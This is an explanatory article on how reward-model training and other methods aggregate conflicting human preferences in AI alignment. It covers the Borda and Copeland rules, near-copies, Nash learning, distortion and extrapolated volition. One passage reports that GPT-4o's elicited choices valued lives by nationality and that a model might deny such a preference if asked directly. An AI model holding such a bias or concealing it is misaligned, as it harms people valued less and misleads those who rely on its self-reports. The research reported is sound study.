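3. Raising r(y) affects every pair that includes y. At the minimum these rates add up to zero, so the predicted shares for y have the same average as the actual shares.
4. The average actual share is y's Borda score. Therefore Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).
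5. Count a comparison of y with itself as a tie, which leaves the order of the Borda scores unchanged. The right-hand side is then the same increasing function of r(y) for every output, so a higher Borda score always goes with a higher reward.

If the library samples its pairs evenly, the best scores are about 0.61 for Warn, 0.20 for Block and 0 for Open. They give these predictions:

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
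|---|---|---|
| Warn over Open | 60% | 64.9% |
| Warn over Block | 65% | 60.1% |
| Block over Open | 60% | 55.1% |

Every prediction is off by about five points, but Warn's average is 62.5 per cent in both columns. Warn comes first, as it does under the Borda count, although nobody at the library chose that rule.

The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs. In the ideal case, this multiplies each output's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the output's reward, and β is larger when the penalty for moving away from the original model is weaker. If the three policies start out equally likely, β = 1 gives Warn 45 per cent, Block 30 and Open 25. With β = 10, the same modest lead in reward gives Warn 98 per cent.

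Many developers first take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winners. Every actual share is then 1 or 0, so an output's average share depends only on how many rivals it beats, which is the Copeland rule. Warn still wins in the library example, but among the 23 voters in Conitzer and colleagues' example, C's win under the Borda count becomes a three-way tie, because C's seven-vote majority over A now counts the same as A's one-vote majority over B. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a related finding by Xiao and colleagues that training respects majorities and ranks a Condorcet winner first if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Those labels are also all-or-nothing, but one person's label is weak evidence of what most people prefer.

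### Near-copies

Suppose 60 people prefer response A to response B, and 40 prefer B to A. A wins by 60 Borda points to 40. Now add B′, a near-copy of B that everyone ranks just below B:

| Group | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | A, B, B′ | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 people | B, B′, A | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | | 120 | 140 | 40 |

B now beats A, although nobody has changed their mind about the two.

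This example works only if everyone notices that B is slightly better than B′. If people chose between the copies by tossing a coin, A would still win, but near-copies can change other results even then. Among the 23 voters, C has a Borda score of 54.3 per cent and B has 52.2. If we add a copy of B and voters toss a coin between the two, B gets 51.4 per cent and C gets 50.7. B overtakes C because B ties with its copy, while C loses to the copy as well as to B.

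Annotators usually compare responses from a language model, and language models often produce near-copies. A model may give one answer in a dozen wordings and another only once. Sampling some responses more often than others has the same effect as copying them. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* warns that developers may oversample long or controversial responses, and that this changes the aggregation rule that training applies.

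Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that under standard training, adding a near-copy of one response can substantially change the rewards of other responses. To fix this, they give more weight to unusual responses. They represent responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. The weight of a response is the fraction of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data. Training then multiplies the loss on each comparison by the weights of both responses.

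They illustrate the weights with a square whose sides have length 1. Three responses at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9,1) lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The copy and the original share the remaining 0.42, so together they count for little more than the original did alone. Similarly, if the two copies of B share B's original weight in the example with 23 voters, C wins again.

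The proof assumes that a small change in a response only slightly changes how likely each person is to choose it. The example with 60 and 40 people breaks this assumption, because everyone picks B over its near-copy every time. If A has a weight of 0.5 and each copy of B has 0.25, A's weighted score is 55 per cent and B's is 57.5 per cent, so B still wins. The method also needs enough comparisons between every pair of responses, and a good measure of distance. For example, a developer would not want two medical answers that differ by a single "not" to share a weight. Halpern and colleagues observe that developers have to specify when two responses count as close, although they no longer have to find duplicates.

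Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on descriptions of Paris. A small OpenAI model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. With standard training, descriptions featuring romance had the highest average reward, but adding near-copies to the data put those featuring art first. With the weights, adding near-copies hardly changed the averages. The researchers built the data to show the problem, and they don't claim to know how often it arises in practice.

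### Unanimous preferences that training reverses

So far we have assumed that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model has to score responses that weren't in its training data, so it computes scores from features of the text, and changing one response's score changes others too. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such a model can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers.

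Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this happens with an example that needs only one annotator. To put numbers on it, suppose the reward model scores responses by detail and politeness, and the annotator values politeness twice as much as detail:

| Response | Detail | Politeness | Value to the annotator | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
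| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The trained model ranks b above c, the reverse of the annotator's ranking. Suppose the squares of the two weights must add up to 1, so that neither can grow without limit. The loss is then lowest when the weight on detail is about 0.998 and the weight on politeness is 0.055. Response a differs from b and c mainly in detail, and by a large amount, so a high weight on detail greatly reduces the loss on both of its comparisons. The features of b and c are so similar that their comparison adds about 0.7 to the loss whichever is ranked higher. Weights in the annotator's proportions would rank all three responses correctly, but the total loss would be 1.68 instead of 1.34.

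When annotators disagree, training can produce the same error without an explicit limit on the weights. A large score gap between two disputed responses increases the loss from everyone who prefers the lower-scoring one, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Training then fits the comparisons that affect the loss most, which may not include a pair on which everyone agrees.

Hollender and Kraiczy apply this to developers who judge responses by written principles. If each principle is treated as a voter, a response that is less helpful and more toxic than another could still get the higher reward. They also prove that a more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily prevent this. Polynomials of any fixed degree can fail in the same way, and so can neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, within suitable limits on their parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the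 result extends to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

Better data can help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a weighted sum of features respects every unanimous preference, including preferences about pairs outside the training data, if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between responses evenly, each pair differs by the same amount, and at least two voters differ. Even coverage is not enough if the sizes of the differences vary. In the example above, the developer could rescale the differences so that a small difference in politeness would count as much as a large one in detail.

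Even with such ideal data, training can contradict a majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always a fault. If one principle has 51 per cent of the votes and another has 49, following the majority on every pair means ignoring the second principle entirely, and a designer may prefer a compromise. Developers could change the training method instead of the data. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The algorithm contradicts unanimous and majority preferences less often than Bradley–Terry training does.

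### Answering as a random annotator would

In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues described the same training differently in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. For a model that repeatedly chooses between two outputs, they proved that pooling everyone's labels has the same expected effect on each person as picking an annotator at random for each query and following that annotator's choice.

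The proof resembles the third step of the Borda derivation. For each query, let *m* be the share of labels that favour the first output, *q* the trained model's probability of choosing it, and *α* the difference between the two outputs' features. At the end of training,

average over queries of (m − q) × α = 0

The trained model and the random annotators therefore produce the same features on average. If a person's utility is a weighted sum of these features, that person's expected utility is the same under both procedures.

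The library's three scores fit this result exactly. If the assistant faces each of the three comparisons equally often and follows the predicted shares in the table, it will choose Warn 41.7 per cent of the time, Block 31.7 per cent and Open 26.7 per cent. A librarian who asked a random member each time would choose each policy as often as the assistant does. The two procedures differ by about five percentage points on each comparison, but the differences cancel out across the three.

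The result holds only if the mix of queries is the same in training and in use, the features capture everything people care about, and the model chooses with the probabilities it learned. If developers optimise harder for reward, as with β = 10, the model will choose Warn almost every time. The same reward model can therefore lead to something close to a lottery among annotators or something close to the Borda winner, depending on how strongly developers optimise for its scores.

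This also affects whether annotators can gain by lying. Suppose an honest annotator always labels the output they prefer as better. Each label raises the chance of the output it favours on that query, so a false label only makes a result the annotator likes less more likely. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by misreporting in this case. If each annotator also supplies the same share of the labels on every query, the method is equivalent to choosing a dictator at random, as when the library drew one member and adopted that person's favourite.

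Real annotators are less consistent. A member who mildly prefers Warn to Open might choose Warn 60 per cent of the time when answering sincerely. She would do better to choose it every time, as though her preference were much stronger. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such exaggeration always benefits the annotator when choices are noisy, although the results come very close to those of the random dictatorship when annotators are nearly consistent. If developers push the model towards the highest reward, annotators can also manipulate it as they would a Borda count, by ranking their favourite's main rival last.

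A lottery among annotators also gives no weight to how much each of them has at stake. If one person in a hundred would suffer badly from an answer that the other 99 slightly prefer, that person still decides only one time in a hundred. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest possible total utility.

### Training without a single score

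*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the scores with a preference model, which takes two responses at once and predicts the share of annotators who prefer one to the other. These predictions don't have to fit a single ranking, so they can represent a cycle.

Training then becomes a game between two language models. Each produces a response to the same prompt, and its payoff is the predicted share of annotators who prefer its response. The goal is a model that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

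choose π to maximise the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

Here π and π′ are the two models' ways of responding, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither model can do better by changing how it responds. Developers can't try every opponent, so one of the proposed algorithms trains the model against a mixture of its current and original versions. The researchers proved that a simple version of this algorithm reaches the equilibrium and tested it on summarising text. As in training with a reward model, a penalty keeps the trained model close to the original.

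For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses and no penalty, Nash learning's equilibrium is a maximal lottery. The library would always get Warn. If the preferences of three equal groups form a cycle, a reward model gives all three policies the same score, so training leaves the language model's probabilities unchanged. An assistant that initially chose Open nine times in ten would continue to do so. Nash learning would make it choose each policy one third of the time.

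Nash learning also handles the example where the uniqueness weights failed. A beats both B and B′ by 60 to 40, so A wins with certainty, no matter how strongly people prefer one copy to the other. Exact copies never meaningfully change a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies sometimes can, however close they are to the original. A preference model must also generalise from limited data, so it may mispredict what annotators would choose.

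### Reasons for following annotators

Developers seldom defend the rule their training applies. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe loss functions as implicit aggregation rules that often receive no explicit moral scrutiny. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that technical reports often give only some of the reasons for such choices, or none. It distinguishes three roles annotators could have: extending the developers' own judgement, providing evidence, or exercising authority.

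If annotators extend the developers' judgement, they apply the developers' guidelines to more cases than the developers could check themselves. Most disagreement between annotators is then error, so it makes sense to assume a shared preference and average out the noise. But the resulting assistant follows the developers' values. The annotators' own preferences have no moral weight in this process, so the process can't count as applying preference-based ethics.

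Maskin's argument that rankings reveal strength of preference seems to support the Borda count if annotators provide evidence of what would satisfy people most. But that argument assumes no prior information about the options, and a developer may know that B′ is a paraphrase of B. The number of responses between A and B also depends on what a language model happened to write, so if this number affects annotators' relative influence, the rule rests on an arbitrary convention. Uniqueness weights reduce the problem, but they depend on a choice of distance measure.

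Noise in people's choices provides some further evidence of how strongly they care, because people with weak preferences choose less consistently. But it barely distinguishes strong preferences from even stronger ones. If one annotator chose Block 99 times in 100, and another, who cares far more, chose it 999 times in 1,000, their labels would look almost the same.

The case for the lottery among annotators and for Nash learning is stronger if annotators have authority because each person has an equal claim to a say. The lottery gives each annotator an equal chance to decide, so if one annotator in a hundred wants the assistant to insult foreigners, it will do so in one relevant answer in a hundred. Nash learning would exclude the insults if a majority preferred a polite answer to every alternative, but it would also leave a minority of 49 per cent with no influence on such a question. People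 who agree that everyone's preferences matter can still disagree about whether an equal say means an equal chance of deciding or an equal vote in every comparison.

Both arguments also require the annotators to be the people with the claim, or at least to represent them. But in pooled training, a contractor who labels ten times as many comparisons as a colleague has about ten times the influence, and a parent who never uses the library's assistant and wasn't hired to label its answers has no influence.

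## Whether learning can find the right aggregation rule

A developer who can't justify the Borda count or a lottery among annotators might hope that a capable enough AI system would work out the right rule for itself. Developers don't write down what makes a summary good either, and language models learn that from examples. But a system could learn three different things here:

- each person's preferences, such as the 10, 2 and 0 that the 40 give to Open, Warn and Block;
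- the scale on which one person's 10 compares with another person's 10;
- the rule for combining preferences once they are on one scale.

People who hope for an objective answer may also mean different things by "objective". They may mean that the data fix the answer without anyone having to make a value judgment, that learners built in different ways would all arrive at it, or that it is true whatever anyone thinks, as moral realists believe some moral claims are. An answer can be objective in one of these senses but not the others. For example, learners could all arrive at the same false answer, just as thermometers with the same manufacturing fault all show the same wrong temperature.

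### Preferences and mistakes

Systems that learn preferences from behaviour have to allow for mistakes, because people often fail to choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the person wants. The planner turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases.

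Suppose a library member always asks the assistant to show a notice first. At least three pairs explain this:

- She wants notices and chooses well.
- She doesn't care about notices and asks for them out of habit.
- She dislikes notices and reliably picks whatever is worst for her.

All three predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer won't help. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A system that guesses the wrong reward function and pursues it could do at least half as badly as the worst possible policy.

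Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann find that this doesn't solve the problem when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair of preferences and a way of choosing. A program for "she wants notices and chooses well" needs only a short addition to become "she wants the opposite and chooses badly". They also argue, less formally, that the explanation we would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify each bias in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

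Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) replied in *Occam's Razor May Be Sufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that this reasoning would prove too much, since it would also apply to physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and one could invent silly combinations of these too, yet simplicity seems to serve physicists well. The shortest description of human behaviour may likewise involve people's actual wants and biases. This is a fair reply to the informal part of the argument. But even if the reasonable pair of wants and planning is the simplest, its mirror image, with both reversed, is longer by only a small fixed amount. Simplicity would then favour the right answer only slightly, however much data the system had.

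Other researchers have looked for extra assumptions that would be enough. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) separately tested the assumptions that people are close to rational and that the system already knows what people want in some tasks. In 2020, Armstrong considered whether access to the workings of the brain would help. He concluded that someone would still have to say which of those workings count as preferences.

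Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and point out that people must already share many of them, since we often agree about when somebody has made a mistake. Ron asked for the medicine that wouldn't cure his pneumonia, but his case is easy because nearly everyone assumes that he wants to recover. A system that starts from the same assumption can learn his preference, though the data alone don't determine it. Cases like that of the woman who was never allowed to read novels are harder, because people's assumptions about them differ.

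### Labels that hide what is at stake

Suppose the system can recognise mistakes and every annotator answers honestly. Suppose also that everyone's utilities are on one scale from 0 to 1. Here are two populations that could replace output x with output y:

| | The 60% who prefer y | The 40% who prefer x | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population | gain 0.1 each | lose 0.9 each | −0.30 |
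| Second population | gain 0.9 each | lose 0.1 each | +0.50 |

A utilitarian should keep x in the first population and switch to y in the second. But if each annotator only reports which output they prefer, 60 per cent of the labels favour y in both populations. Hiring more annotators would make that estimate more precise, but it wouldn't help distinguish the two populations.

People with weak preferences choose inconsistently, but that doesn't reliably reveal the difference either. In the Bradley–Terry model, if everyone values y above x by 0.41 points, each person picks y 60 per cent of the time. Now suppose that nine people in ten value y above x by 0.69 points, and so pick it two thirds of the time, while the tenth would lose 10 points from y and almost never picks it. Again, 60 per cent of the labels favour y, but y is now worse than x by 0.38 points on average.

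*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem is general. Under any continuous model of how people choose, no method can learn which output has the highest average utility if annotators are anonymous and fall into at least two types. Anonymous labels may not even reveal how much real disagreement there is. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether a split in the labels comes from lasting differences between people or from people who had no preference but had to pick a side.

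### How much a rule can lose

A rule that can't find the best option might still find a good one. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best attainable total utility and the total the rule achieves with limited information. A distortion of 1 means the rule always achieves the best attainable total, and a distortion of 3 means it achieves a third of that total in the worst case.

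Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for people whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and who choose according to a Bradley–Terry model. A number β describes how consistently they choose. At β = 5, for example, someone who values one output at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. If each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

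(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited data and a long list of options. This comes to 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. The loss grows as people become more consistent, because a person who almost always picks their favourite gives little sign of how much they care.

The proof uses a population in which every comparison ends in a tie. For example, with β = 5, suppose a fifth of the people value one special option at 1 and every other option at 0, while the rest value the special option at 0 and every other option at 0.1. The minority's stronger preference offsets its smaller size, so the special option wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and a small adjustment to the group sizes makes it exactly half. The other options also tie with each other, because each person values them equally. The special option has an average utility of about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for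 the others, but the labels don't distinguish it, so with many options any rule will probably fail to choose it.

Maximal lotteries, and therefore Nash learning, achieve this lowest possible distortion exactly. The Borda count, which standard training applies, does worse, with a distortion between about β and about β²/4 when β is large. Gölz and colleagues prove that if developers keep the trained model close to the original one, as they usually do, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee. But in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the outputs that annotators compare and the outputs that the original model tends to produce. They find that when the two match, a version of standard training that limits extreme rewards comes within a constant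 factor of the best possible distortion.

These results give a utilitarian developer a good reason to prefer Nash learning, or at least to have annotators compare typical outputs. They don't support utilitarianism itself, because distortion measures every rule by the total utility it achieves. They also assume that everyone's utilities are already on a shared scale from 0 to 1, which is a form of normalisation.

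### Asking people for more

Developers could collect more information from each person, most simply a second comparison. In the two Bradley–Terry populations above, 60 per cent of labels favour y. But if each person answers the same question twice, independently, their answers match 52 per cent of the time in the first population and 60 per cent in the second. The match rate shows how much of the disagreement is stable. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much preferences vary and correct the training for it, though only approximately.

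They also consider a case with much richer data, where every type of person labels every pair of outputs. They trained a language model, Llama-3-8B, on labels from three types of simulated annotators, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The reward model learned from anonymous labels agreed with the true average 89.6 per cent of the time, while one trained only on pairs where all three types agreed reached 93.9 per cent. They also prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the language model directly on the labels and reliably reaches the best average must discard the pairs on which the types disagree. A developer who wants to use those pairs has to train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores.

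*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this. It proves that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility, and that two per person are enough to find the entire distribution of preferences. A developer could then also account for inequality, for example by penalising options whose benefits are very uneven. In the paper's model, each person's values are an arrow in a space of features, and each question asks which side of the space the arrow points towards. If the developer draws the questions evenly from all directions, adds up the directions people say yes to and subtracts the ones they say no to, the result points the same way as the average arrow.

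The method works because every arrow has length 1. If Felix cares ten times as much as Dora about everything, his arrow should be ten times as long, but the extra length wouldn't change his answers. By fixing the lengths, Ge and colleagues decide how the strength of Felix's preferences compares with Dora's before anyone answers a question.

Asking people for their favourite of three options shows which preferences go together. Suppose a library is choosing between three policies, Open, Warn and Block, and every pair divides people equally. If people's views of the three policies are unrelated, each policy will be the favourite of a third. If people regard Warn and Block as nearly the same, half will pick Open and about a quarter will pick each of the others. Pairwise comparisons can't distinguish these cases, because both produce 50–50 splits. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri,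 Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-three answers recover the average utilities and the correlations between them if utilities follow a multidimensional bell curve. Even then, the zero point and unit of the overall utility scale are conventions. Without the bell-curve assumption, multiplying any individual's utilities by ten would leave every answer unchanged.

Developers could also record how long each person takes to answer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists often apply to quick decisions. In this model, a person collects noisy impressions of two options and answers when the balance in favour of one reaches a threshold. People with stronger preferences tend to answer sooner. If everyone has the same threshold, one timed choice per anonymous person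 is enough to recover average utility as the data grow, and the distortion falls to 1. The researchers tested the method on almost 14,000 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. Including response times brought the estimate slightly closer to the average of the participants' individually estimated preferences than using the choices alone.

That is the most promising of these ideas, partly because response times take almost no effort to collect. However, a careful annotator has a higher threshold than a hasty one, so she takes longer to express the same preference, and the method would treat her as caring less. Echenique and colleagues discuss ways to relax the assumption of a shared threshold, but the model also measures each preference against the noise in that person's own thinking. It therefore treats two people with equally clear impressions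 as having equally strong preferences, which is another convention about how to compare them. Annotators who know that faster answers count as stronger preferences can also speed up to give their preferences more weight.

### Learning the rule from decisions

One of Shirali and colleagues' results appears to show that data can also select the rule. They find that only weighted sums rank outputs the same way for every set of utilities that fits people's choices, because choices depend only on differences in utility. Adding five points to all of one group's utilities changes none of their choices, but it may change who is worst off, and therefore the ranking under a rule that favours the worst-off.

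This result doesn't show that adding up is the right rule. A developer who cares about the badly off but can't identify them from labels should look for other information about them. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation rule a social and policy question, and suggest that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

A more direct approach is to learn the rule from someone who already applies one. Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study a policymaker who ranks options by a power mean of people's utilities. For equal weights, its formula is

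M = (average of uᵖ)^(1/p)

The number p determines the rule. At p = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which gives the same ranking as the Nash product with a baseline of 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off person counts. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that a learner can recover such a rule from a manageable number of past judgments, even noisy ones.

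In the library example, Block wins at p = 1 and Warn wins at any p below about 0.43. If one librarian's past decisions fit p = 1 and her successor's fit p = 0.3, the system could learn both rules accurately and would recommend Block for the first librarian and Warn for the second. It would have no basis for saying which was right. Learning a librarian's rule is still useful, because she may not know what rule she has been following and might want to change it once she sees it written down.

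The method also needs everyone's utilities on a common scale before it starts. If it has to learn the weights as well, it can't tell why a librarian favours the 40. She may think they feel more strongly than their ratings show, or she may give them more weight. Multiplying their utilities by a constant and reducing their weight to match changes none of her decisions. The scale is therefore hard to separate from the rule, just as preferences are hard to separate from mistakes.

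An and Du review another line of work, in which researchers train neural networks to act as auctions or voting rules. Networks trained to maximise a seller's revenue have rediscovered the designs that economists had already proved best, and have beaten standard designs in some cases where the best design is unknown. The networks learn these mechanisms from scratch, but the researchers choose the goal. Researchers can also set requirements for a voting rule, for example by building the network so that swapping two voters doesn't change the result, or by penalising it when it contradicts a unanimous preference. Training then finds the rule that best meets those requirements, but the designer still has to justify them.

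### Rules that language models have already learned

Language models may pick up ways of weighing people's interests that no one taught them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made models choose between many pairs of described outcomes, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Larger models' answers fitted these functions better and contained fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

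The researchers varied the number of lives at stake to find the numbers at which a model would be indifferent between two groups of people, and expressed these as exchange rates. By this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. A model might deny any such preference if asked directly.

The utilities of more capable models also resembled each other more. This is a weak kind of convergence between learners, because these models learned from much of the same text. Few people would take the exchange rates as evidence that an American life is worth less. Mazeika and colleagues treated them as a fault and showed that they could retrain a model to follow the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly instead.

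Later tests cast doubt on how stable such preferences are. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' apparent values changed with small differences in how the questions were presented. When they gave a model the option of expressing no preference between lives in different countries, it mostly chose that option. A forced choice can make a slight tendency, or even a habit of picking the first option, look like a firm ranking. The fitted function may still predict the model's answers to other forced choices, but this doesn't establish that the model has a settled view about how much each person counts.

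### Agreement after reflection

The best case for recovering an objective rule relies on what people would think after much more reflection rather than what they choose now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. It would also follow people's extrapolated wishes about how to extrapolate, so the designers would not have to impose their own views on the method.

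Much disagreement would probably disappear. The member who favours Warn for the teenagers' sake might change her mind if she knew how notices affect them. Some of the 35 may have false beliefs about what the novels do to readers. Reflection could also reduce disagreement about the rule itself. Few people know that adding a near-copy of one response can change the winner under the Borda count, and some of its supporters might give it up if they learned this. If people who started with very different views all came to accept the same rule, that would be impressive evidence for it, as when independent laboratories get the same measurement.

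But there is more than one way to reflect. Armstrong and Mindermann describe philosophers' accounts of ideal reflection as "underdefined and disputed", and cite evidence that people's considered judgments depend on how they reach them. In experiments by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. The order of questions can also affect what people report about their own values. Two simulations of the same person could therefore disagree after reading the same arguments in different orders. The AI could run every order, but it would then need a rule for combining the results.

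The same need arises when different people disagree. Suppose the library's hundred members reflect for a long time and keep their present preferences. Then 60 per cent would prefer Warn to Open, and 65 per cent would prefer Warn to Block. If 60 per cent is enough agreement to act on, the assistant should adopt Warn. If the threshold is 70 per cent, it should keep whatever policy the library started with. Yudkowsky thought it should take less agreement to stop the AI from acting than to make it act. That is a sensible precaution, but any such threshold is part of an aggregation rule, and so is the decision to give each person's extrapolated wishes equal weight.

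Harsanyi and Rawls both thought for decades about how to combine people's conflicting interests. They knew each other's arguments well, but still disagreed about whether to maximise average utility or to favour the worst-off. Perhaps they would have agreed given far more time. People with very different tastes can check the same mathematical proof, but philosophers test an aggregation rule by comparing its results with their own judgments about particular cases. Someone who would let many small benefits outweigh one terrible loss can be as consistent as someone who wouldn't.

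There may still be a right rule, and the results about labels and behaviour don't rule out that an AI system could think of an argument that would have persuaded both Harsanyi and Rawls. People would have to judge that argument as they judge other philosophical arguments, by whether its premises are true. Preference data couldn't replace the argument, because even complete data about what people want would fit Harsanyi's and Rawls's views equally well.

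### Choices that come before learning

Seth Baum argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that designers can't leave to the AI the three decisions that he and Slavkovik later listed: whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. The first includes whether to count children, future generations or AI systems. An AI can't follow society's views until somebody has settled all three. He counts extrapolated volition among the proposals that face this problem.

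The designers' starting point matters even if the AI can later revise it by asking people, because it can determine whom the AI asks. In the library example, suppose the library adds up ratings, and 21 local teenagers who aren't members have the same preferences as the 40. If their ratings count, Open's total rises from 400 to 610 and beats Block's 550. Now suppose people vote on whether to count the teenagers, and everyone votes for the result they prefer. If only the hundred members vote, they exclude the teenagers by 60 to 40. If the teenagers vote too, the vote is 61 to 60 to include them. An assistant that began with either electorate would find that its voters supported the choice.

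Revision could still help if the members cared about fairness as well as the outcome, since some of the 60 might then vote to include the teenagers. The designers could also start from an electorate and a rule that many people already accept, and make both easy to change. But before the system had learned anything, they would need a reason to think this starting point was fair. Baum adds that designers who reject social choice and directly program an ethical theory into the AI will face some of the same questions, since building a utilitarian machine also requires deciding whose utility to count.

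## Aggregation rules applied to real people's preferences

Since 2017, several research groups have applied explicit rules to real people's choices, after deciding for themselves whose views count and how to measure and combine them. Wojtowicz and colleagues published the widest comparison in August 2026. They used four existing sets of choices to calculate how well each person would fare under different rules.

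| Subject | Who chose | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Survey respondents, about 400 comparisons each | Two patients who need the same kidney |
| Food donation | 19 people involved with a food charity, 45 comparisons each | Two organisations that could receive a donation |
| Trolley problems | Visitors to the Moral Machine website | Two groups of characters, only one of which a car can spare |
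| Language-model responses | 2,387 annotators, at least 20 comparisons each | Two responses to the same prompt |

The researchers described the options by features, such as how many years of life a patient would gain, and estimated how much each feature mattered to each person. They then measured each person's welfare relative to a coin toss between the two options. Suppose Ada's utility is 4 points higher for one option than for the other. If a model picks her preferred option 75 per cent of the time, her welfare is (0.75 − 0.5) × 4 = 1. If it picks that option 25 per cent of the time, her welfare is −1, which means she would have been better off with the coin toss.

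Three of the rules did not protect individuals: adding up utilities, training one model on everybody's pooled labels, and a random dictatorship. For the language-model responses, all three left some of the 2,387 annotators worse off than a coin toss would. Even though a random dictatorship is a lottery, someone whose tastes are the opposite of most people's will lose most of the draws.

These results depend on how well the estimates capture what people want. When tested on choices the researchers had held back, the estimates predicted 88 per cent correctly for kidneys, 80 per cent for food, 75 per cent for responses and only 60 per cent for trolley problems. The method also estimates how strong people's preferences are from how consistently they choose, so a consistent person counts for more in the total than an erratic one who may care just as much.

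### The cost of a guaranteed minimum

Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested harm-bounded alignment, which looks for the highest total welfare that leaves nobody below a chosen floor:

maximise w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, with Uᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every person i

Here U is a person's welfare, w is their weight in the total and b is their floor. A floor of 0 guarantees that nobody does worse than with a coin toss. Other floors limit each person's loss to 5 per cent of the best they could have got, or raise the worst-off person as high as possible. The researchers proved that the solution is still a weighted sum, but with extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below their floors.

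The library's ratings show how much this can lower the total. If the library picked one of its three policies at random, with equal chances, the 40 would expect 4 points each, the 35 about 3.7 and the 25 exactly 6. Any change in the probabilities that helps one group hurts another, so the library can guarantee every group at least that much only by picking at random with equal chances. The total then falls from Block's 550 to about 438. If the guarantee is lowered by one point for each group, the highest possible total is 505, reached by choosing Open 30 per cent of the time and Block 70 per cent. Only the 40 then get no more than their guaranteed minimum. This in effect gives them the weight of 55 people, which is just enough to make Open and Block tie.

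With the 2,387 annotators, average welfare also fell as the floor rose. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people who would otherwise have dropped below the floor, and leaving one of them out of the data would have made everyone else better off. Who these people are is less certain, because estimates of how each person's participation affects every other person correlated at only 0.39 between two random halves of the data.

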